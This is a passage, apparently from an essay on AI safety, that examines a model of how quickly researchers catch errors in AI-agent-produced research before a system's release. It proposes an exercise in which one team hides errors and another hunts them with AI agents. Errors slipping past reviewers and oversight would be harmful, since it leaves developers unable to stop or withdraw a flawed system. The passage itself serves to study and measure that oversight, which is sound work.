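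The rate at which researchers find visible errors probably isn't constant either. They find the easy ones first, so discoveries should slow down, as Gillen expects. Some checks may not become ten times faster when the agents do. Once researchers find an error, someone with authority still has to stop the release or withdraw the system.

The illustration is too pessimistic because it leaves out some possibilities. An error may cause only minor harm at first, so the developer can find and repair it after release. The developer also need not set the release date in advance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them with the help of AI agents. If a developer timed the second team's searches, it could replace the invented 36 months with a measured figure for errors of that kind and set the release date accordingly.
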